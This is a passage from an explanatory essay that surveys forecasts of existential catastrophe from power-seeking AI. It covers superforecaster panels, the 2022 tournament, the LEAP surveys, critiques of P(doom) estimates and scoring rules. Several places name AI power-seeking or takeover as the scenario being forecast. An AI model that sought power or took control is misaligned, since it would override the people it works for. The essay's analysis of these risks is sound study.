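In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters gave the first three premises probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58%. These multiply to a 42% chance that the world will have dangerous systems that are easier to build than safe ones, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The superforecasters gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to a 0.5% chance that an existential catastrophe would follow, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%.

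Carlsmith did not change his view much. He wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, and he thought the sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help much. Still, replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would only raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would stop an AI disaster from growing.

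The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. The gap could arise because multiplying medians needn't give the median of the products, but critics of long arguments see another cause, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that people are reluctant to give any one step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the total, and that people judging a later step find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, and he would add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could occur even if some of the premises were false. But he notes that a single direct guess can err in the opposite direction, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

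*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the more basic criticism that Carlsmith starts from avoiding a catastrophe when he should start from reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. The AI researcher Nate Soares similarly thinks that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The choice of starting point can affect the estimate more than any of the inputs. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74%.

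### A model with uncertain inputs

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, which researchers on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built in the software Analytica. Users can enter their own six probabilities and compare them with those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request. They can also decide how much weight to give broader arguments that don't depend on Carlsmith's steps, such as the argument that building a more capable species is dangerous in itself.

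The reviewers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 9.15%, but they disagreed so widely that the modellers doubted whether any single aggregate was credible. The modellers therefore replaced each input with a distribution that matched the spread of the reviewers' answers. They estimated that about one expert in ten would put the probability above 17%, and about one in twenty above 27%.

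The modellers also started from Carlsmith's answers and entered distributions that made each one more uncertain. The median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%. Bates had already reported a similar fall in an analysis of parameter uncertainty. These results can make it look as though being less certain about the answers reduces the risk itself.

As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and someone thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Using the average of 50% for each step gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. The four equally likely combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median is 9% but the mean is still 25%. The modellers argue that the mean is the right answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?", and it hardly changed in their model. If they had instead listed what must go right to avoid a catastrophe, the same uncertainty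 would have pushed the median towards catastrophe.

They also treated the six inputs as independent, though they acknowledge this probably isn't true. Someone who thinks safe systems are hard to build will probably also think that dangerous ones are hard to stop. In the two-step example, if both probabilities are always high or low together, the mean rises from 25% to 41%. This assumption may also help to explain why the model's curve has half of all experts below 1%, although the median of the actual reviewers was 9.15%.

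Both exercises rely on judgements from 2021 and 2022. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turned Carlsmith's premises into claims to check against the evidence, but the newest probabilities come from panels that forecast the catastrophe directly.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest early panel was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they reviewed another team's arguments before settling on their answers.

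Accuracy is hard to reward on such questions, because a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction can't be paid for it. The institute used a method called reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other skilled forecasters will answer and earn money for getting close. If a forecaster believes the others are competent and honest, and has no way to coordinate with them, the best guess at their answer is also the forecaster's best guess at the truth. The method works less well if the forecaster thinks the others are mistaken, because it then rewards an accurate prediction of the mistake. Participants gave their own forecasts separately, so they could still disagree openly, and they could also earn bonuses for arguments that persuaded other people.

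The institute published the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of these experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Scott Alexander, whose own estimate for extinction from AI was 33%, asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether figures this low should make worried people less worried.

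The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers are also good at predicting the distant future. The institute was still testing whether they are.

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. Several participants later blamed the format. One said that comments on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the reasoning behind it was half forgotten. Another recalled barely any arguing. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

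The choice of participants may have affected the estimates as much as the discussion did. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Carlsmith similarly admits, about his own estimate, that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

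The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public for their estimates either as percentages or as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. People who answered in odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters much less, because most of the experts already had firm opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change their estimates by a factor of 100.

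### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines, and the institute scored 38 whose answers were known by the middle of 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
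|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is stronger evidence against the superforecasters' views on how fast AI would improve than against their low estimates of extinction risk. The group that reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 already gave his first premise a probability of 80%, and raising that to 100% would increase the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.26%. Their optimism depends mostly on the later premises, which none of these four questions tested.

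Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried about existential risk than the least accurate quarter, so the results don't show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extinction. A good record on ordinary questions also may not carry over to rare events.

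### Estimates from 2026

The institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 on whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The 2022 tournament included a similar question.

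| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

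Experts in 2026 gave lower figures than experts in 2022, but they were different people chosen in a different way, so the drop doesn't show that anyone has become less worried. The effect of faster progress is clearer. The median expert thought the risk would be about five times higher in the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, than in the slow one, where it is a capable assistant. The main reason was that governments and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

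*A major flaw* (2025) argues that the slowest scenario in the panel's 2025 survey already described something close to human-level AI. If the panellists pictured the slow scenario the same way in 2026, the 2% does not estimate the risk in a world where AI stalls.

None of these figures is a probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave over seven billion people alive, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could cause it without any misalignment. An AI could also permanently take control without killing anyone, which these forecasts would not count. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for extinction were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophe. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 experts, their 5% by 2100 corresponds to roughly a 1% chance of extinction. That conversion is crude because the ratio comes from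 other people's medians.

The panel thinks lesser disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists who expected such events but not a global catastrophe often thought early disasters would lead to protective laws. The disagreement over Carlsmith's fifth premise is much the same.

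Another recent survey has far more alarming results because it sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people. The researchers also warned against combining the 18 figures because the categories overlap.

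Some forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive rather than what it will do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defines this as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These forecasts help assess only the first of Carlsmith's six premises.

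The panel can't check most of these questions against an official record, so for some of them panellists predict what other panellists will later conclude. The answers to these are also easy to misread. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because it had misdescribed the answers to one such question.

AI models now make these forecasts too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the institute in September 2026, that shows the median forecast of four leading models. The models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at three times the human experts' figure, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Alexander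 thinks researchers still have to find out how well this carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones about what would happen if some other event came first.

### Why the camps disagree

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to try to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

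The researchers looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. For the worried group, the most important cruxes were about alignment, such as whether anyone would find reliable ways to give AI systems the intended goals. The sceptics would learn most from seeing whether AI systems seek power in harmful ways and whether lethal new technologies appear. The groups could therefore watch the same events for years and still disagree. For example, a breakthrough in alignment would reassure the worried group but mean little to sceptics who never expected AI to seek power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

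In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find better questions for forecasting AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions about events that would shift people's estimates. The method relies on the constraint that someone's possible future estimates must average out to the current one. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will make a serious attempt to seize power by 2030. If such an attempt would raise the estimate to 17%, then reaching 2030 without one should lower it to 2%, because 20% of 17 plus 80% of 2 is 5. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after an attempt but not lower it in the absence of one is being inconsistent. Stating these numbers in advance also makes it harder to explain away whatever happens.

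The 2023 collaboration also found that the groups disagreed less about longer periods. Many of the sceptics' doubts were about this century, and they too saw substantial danger over a much longer future. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave similar answers. They gave the catastrophe he describes a 1% chance by 2070, but put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. For a galaxy-scale population, it makes almost no difference whether humanity loses control in 2090 or 2190, because the settlements that would have followed are lost either way. The relevant probability is therefore the cumulative one, and the two groups are closer on it than their figures for 2100 suggest.

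## The view that the probabilities are too unreliable, and what assessors measure instead

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that all forecasts of extinction from AI are guesses. They object to governments basing policy on these forecasts, but not to their use in academic work or as advice to private companies. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do should give them a reason, and a forecaster's 10% is not a reason unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. Limits on the open release of AI models, for example, would certainly hurt everyone who benefits from open models, in order to prevent a speculative harm.

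The probability of extinction matters a great deal even if one ignores future generations. A 1% chance means an expected loss of 80 million of the people alive today, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that an estimate like 1% could justify enormous spending or even a halt to AI development, when nobody can show that it should be 1% rather than 0.01%.

### No past cases and no theory

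Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

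A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use nuclear test data and physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Willis, Narayanan (a different Narayanan) and colleagues (2024) give typical results in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. An object 30 metres across, big enough to destroy a city, hits about once a century. One 3,000 metres across, which would devastate the world, hits about once in ten million years, so the chance is about 1 in 100,000 per century.

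This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows how badly the same method can do with human behaviour. Researchers compiled over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found that the death tolls follow a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the entire human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. The power law's exponent, which sets how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths increase, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference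 alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Asteroid risk can be estimated from physics and terrorism risk from thousands of past cases, but AI catastrophe offers neither basis for an estimate. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates. Even a perfect estimate of computing power wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the system.

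A comment on their essay argues that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, can't be estimated apart from human action. We can ask how likely an asteroid collision is if nobody tries to prevent it, but without human action there would be no AI. Companies also make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it's hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, since a forecaster could give one probability for a world with a particular law and another for a world without it. A single headline figure for extinction, however, doesn't distinguish between the two.

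### Guesses ten orders of magnitude apart

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the explanations participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

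titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The lowest estimate is about 50,000 times smaller than the chance that a three-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth in the same period.

Part of the explanation is that a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still be sure that it's more than 10,000 and fewer than a few billion, so their guess can't be off by more than five or six orders of magnitude. A guess at the probability of extinction could be off by 20 orders of magnitude.

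People who try to be modest can also end up very far from the truth. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, estimating the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%, treating his ignorance as evidence that an eruption is fairly likely. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

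Breaking the problem into steps may not make the estimate more reliable. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had to survive a series of stages with a 50% chance at each. titotal suspects that Silver went wrong by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of six probabilities is wrong by a factor of three, their product can be wrong by a factor of 729.

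Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, can have an even larger effect. titotal thinks it explains why the public's estimates were so much lower in odds than in percentages. The odds version of the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, which presumably led people to give very small numbers. The percentage version may have raised estimates, because people rarely use percentages below 1%. Well-known estimates can also be anchors. If a prominent thinker puts some danger at 5%, others may settle near 5% out of deference, and their agreement then looks like independent support.

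titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 does exaggerate the disagreement, though, because a single eccentric answer can stretch a range by several orders of magnitude. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of only about 50. That is still a very wide range, and titotal's reasons don't show which end of it is closer to the truth. Ed's kind of modesty makes estimates too high, but people also tend to assume that the future will be like the past, which makes them too low.

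### Reasons to expect overestimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably biased upwards. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, then spend their careers among people who agree. In the AI safety community, a high P(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about extinction, partly because of its overlap with effective altruism. In most fields, new evidence would gradually correct these biases, but there is little evidence about extinction from AI that could change anyone's mind.

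People who hold this view also distrust the scoring methods. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, which later forecasts can't offset. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. This distorts forecasts less than it seems to. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, their best answer under the logarithmic score is the average, 0.505%, which is close to the top of the range but is also the correct overall probability given those beliefs.

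Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers, has a different weakness. The medians from 2022 are now public, so a participant in a new tournament could predict that everyone else will stay close to those medians. Estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates. They leave these out because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom on the basis of a high estimate should have to defend it. That may be a sound rule for lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Forecasters in 2022 also underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is at least some evidence of error in the other direction.

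### What a track record could show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters can't explain their estimates for very unlikely events, no track record could justify trusting those estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. The first may have the better overall record and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers, because the score depends mostly on everyday questions.

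They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a true probability of 0.1% gets 1% from G. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

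The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Here is how F and G would score on an event with a true probability of 0.1%:

| | F says 0.1% | G says 1% |
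|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −6.9 | −4.6 |
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |

F does slightly better than G 999 times in a thousand and much worse the other time. Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, F's lead per question is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score, where ε is G's minimum. With ε at 0.01, these leads are about 0.000025 and 0.00000033.

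The number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is roughly

N = 2.7 × V ÷ d²

Here d is F's average lead per question, and V is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a question, which measures how much luck affects the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different sets of questions, so V includes the luck that both forecasters have on ordinary events. If F says 60% and the event doesn't happen, F's score gets worse, but G's may not. This makes V about 0.5 under the logarithmic score and 0.08 under the Brier score, both far larger than d². Their published answers, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, leave out the constants, which bring them to about two billion and two trillion.

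But forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then have the same luck on 99% of them, and it cancels out when their scores are compared. V falls to about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000000033 under the Brier score, so fewer questions are needed.

| Forecasts needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as published | 100 million | 1 trillion |
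| Different questions, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, counting only those with true odds below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures for shared questions are approximate, because only about five of the thousand or so unlikely events would happen, and the formula works best when more of them do.

Systematic overestimation of this kind can be detected when the minimum is 1%, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "simply empirically undetectable". An organiser could leave out the ordinary questions and ask about a thousand unlikely events, such as whether a particular bank will fail this month. A cruder test needs fewer events. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events.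 This would catch a forecaster who routinely gives a 1% probability to one-in-a-million events.

Smaller exaggerations are much harder to detect. If G's minimum were 1 in 10,000, detecting it would take about 100,000 unlikely events, and if it were 1 in a million, about ten million. Real forecasters would also disagree about the ordinary questions, so luck would again have some effect on the results. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about very small probabilities, but they worry most about estimates of 1% and above.

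Skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to a completely different kind, so a thousand good forecasts about banks would not show that someone can forecast extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that forecast. The scoring argument is much weaker than it first appears, so their case depends mainly on the lack of comparable past events.

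### What to do when nobody knows

Another comment on the essay points out that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.001% either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about how likely extinction is under different policies. They also say that a P(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times too high for anyone who calls themselves a techno-optimist, which would put the limit for optimists at around 0.015%. They do not offer this as an estimate of the risk, but it's hard to set such a limit without some idea of what the numbers mean.

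Governments still have to act on some probability, but they don't always need a precise one. In the earlier example of a delay as bad as losing eight million lives, the government only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.1%. Most of the AI experts and most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk by 2100 above that, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. If the delay were ten times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, which falls between the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and the median expert's 3%. Whether to delay would then depend on which estimate the government used. Unreliable estimates are most damaging in cases like this.

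Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, including a negligible one. The same commenter agrees but asks whether those policies should also work well if the risk is high. Some cheap precautions may work in both cases. Stopping AI development would probably be a poor policy if the risk is negligible, and doing very little would be a poor one if the risk is high.

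The same problem arises in law. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that officials have presented no specific method for calculating risk as the Act defines it. The choice of method can determine the result. For an event that has never happened, an estimate based only on observed frequency is zero, while one that starts from a prior belief is higher. A company assessing its own product could choose the first method and collect as little data as possible, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

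The probability also depends heavily on how the event is defined. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any one conversation with an AI. If people hold ten million conversations a day, the chance that it happens at least once in a year is about 97%, and a company could truthfully report either number.

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which regulators decide how bad a harm would be before they try to estimate its probability. Such a regulator wouldn't ignore extinction just because nobody could estimate its probability. But severity can't be the only test, because governments would then have to prepare for any harm that would be severe enough, including an alien invasion.

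### Assessments with limits

Some researchers avoid the problem by assessing harms that are smaller, sooner or easier to describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to be more specific, starting from the complaint that discussions of extinction rarely explain, step by step, how today's AI systems could develop into ones that threaten humanity.

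In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six dangers over the next 30 years: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues, who carried it out at the research organisation RAND, give probabilities for asteroids and supervolcanoes but decline to give their own for AI. They think there is too little evidence, and that even a structured survey of experts would probably not help with a danger this new. They add that the six dangers arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more information than it gave.

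Instead, they describe how each danger could unfold, how well scientists understand each stage, and where people could intervene. For AI, interventions include human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring of systems after release, and the ability to undo changes that go wrong. None of these requires an agreed probability of catastrophe. Willis and colleagues still make some claims about likelihood. They call the chance of an AI takeover over a century unknowable, but say there is no compelling evidence that one could happen within 30 years. This statement dates from 2024, when AI systems were far less capable, and readers could easily take it as a low estimate.

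In a later RAND study with a more modest aim, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts to find the measures most likely to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. An expert can judge that one law would reduce the risk more than another without knowing how large the risk is.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, do ask for probabilities, but only over five years and with defined levels of harm. The 272 experts they surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided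 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and also covered comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

The experts did this twice, once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. Their answers can therefore be compared across the two scenarios, which a single P(doom) does not allow.

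| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures show what the panel believed, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and each expert may have imagined different safety measures. The outcomes counted as catastrophic also differ in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The $100 billion threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so the 17% for misalignment may largely reflect financial losses. Still,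 the thresholds for deaths and money are fairly clear, and by the end of 2030 people will be able to compare the forecasts with what happened.

A survey can only cover the dangers that somebody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. It aims to move as many as possible out of the last group, using a method borrowed from insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

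Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars. Underwriters, who price insurance, would then independently estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The first team would publish an updated estimate of the risk and start on another scenario. Such detail could lower estimates as well as raise them, because a vague fear may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

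The simplest version of their loss model is

X(t) = Z<sub>1</sub> + Z<sub>2</sub> + … + Z<sub>N(t)</sub>

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected total loss is the average number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. If, on average, a catastrophe happens every 20 years and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $100 billion per decade. The model suits a world that can recover from one disaster and then suffer another. It doesn't suit extinction, which would end the series.

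### From a million deaths to a galaxy

These methods all leave out the potential future population, which matters most in a galaxy-scale estimate. Willis and colleagues' highest category of deaths is "billions or more", so three billion deaths fall into the same category as extinction. They also count only deaths within a few years, which excludes people who would never be born. They did this partly on purpose, because they wanted a framework that people with different views about future generations could all accept. The law behind their work defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, so the definition doesn't cover an AI that permanently took control but kept people alive. Underwriters have no experience that would help them price the loss of a galaxy-scale population.

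Saeri and colleagues set no upper limit on catastrophic harm, but their figures don't separate out the probability of the very worst outcomes. Suppose the 17% for misalignment is right. If one in ten of those catastrophes became existential, the risk of an existential catastrophe would be 1.7%. If only one in a million did, it would be 0.000017%. Nobody in the study estimated that fraction, which matters a great deal if future lives count. With 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> lives at stake, as in the earlier example of a humanity that never leaves the Earth, the expected loss would be 850 billion lives in the first case and 8.5 million in the second. Even the second figure is 50 times the 170,000 expected deaths we get by multiplying 17% by the study's threshold of a million.

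## The view that the calculations overstate what is at stake

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. He multiplies his estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth by a risk reduction of 10<sup>−8</sup>. Someone could agree that future people count fully and that forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and still think a hundred million is far too high.

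In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these calculations overstate what is at stake. The paper adopts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument and objects only to the numbers. Thorstad argues that the calculations treat the risk over the whole future as something one century can change, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and assume that the population will grow as large as its resources allow. An earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), gives the full arithmetic. Its models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they leave out futures in which a misaligned AI takes control and people survive.

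### One century's risk and a billion years' risk

Bostrom's multiplication works only if the 10<sup>−8</sup> is an extra chance of getting all 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which means surviving for ten million centuries. If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup>. That chance reaches one in a hundred million only if *r* is below about 1.8 in a million. Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low. For a 50% chance of surviving that long, *r* must be below 0.07 in a million.

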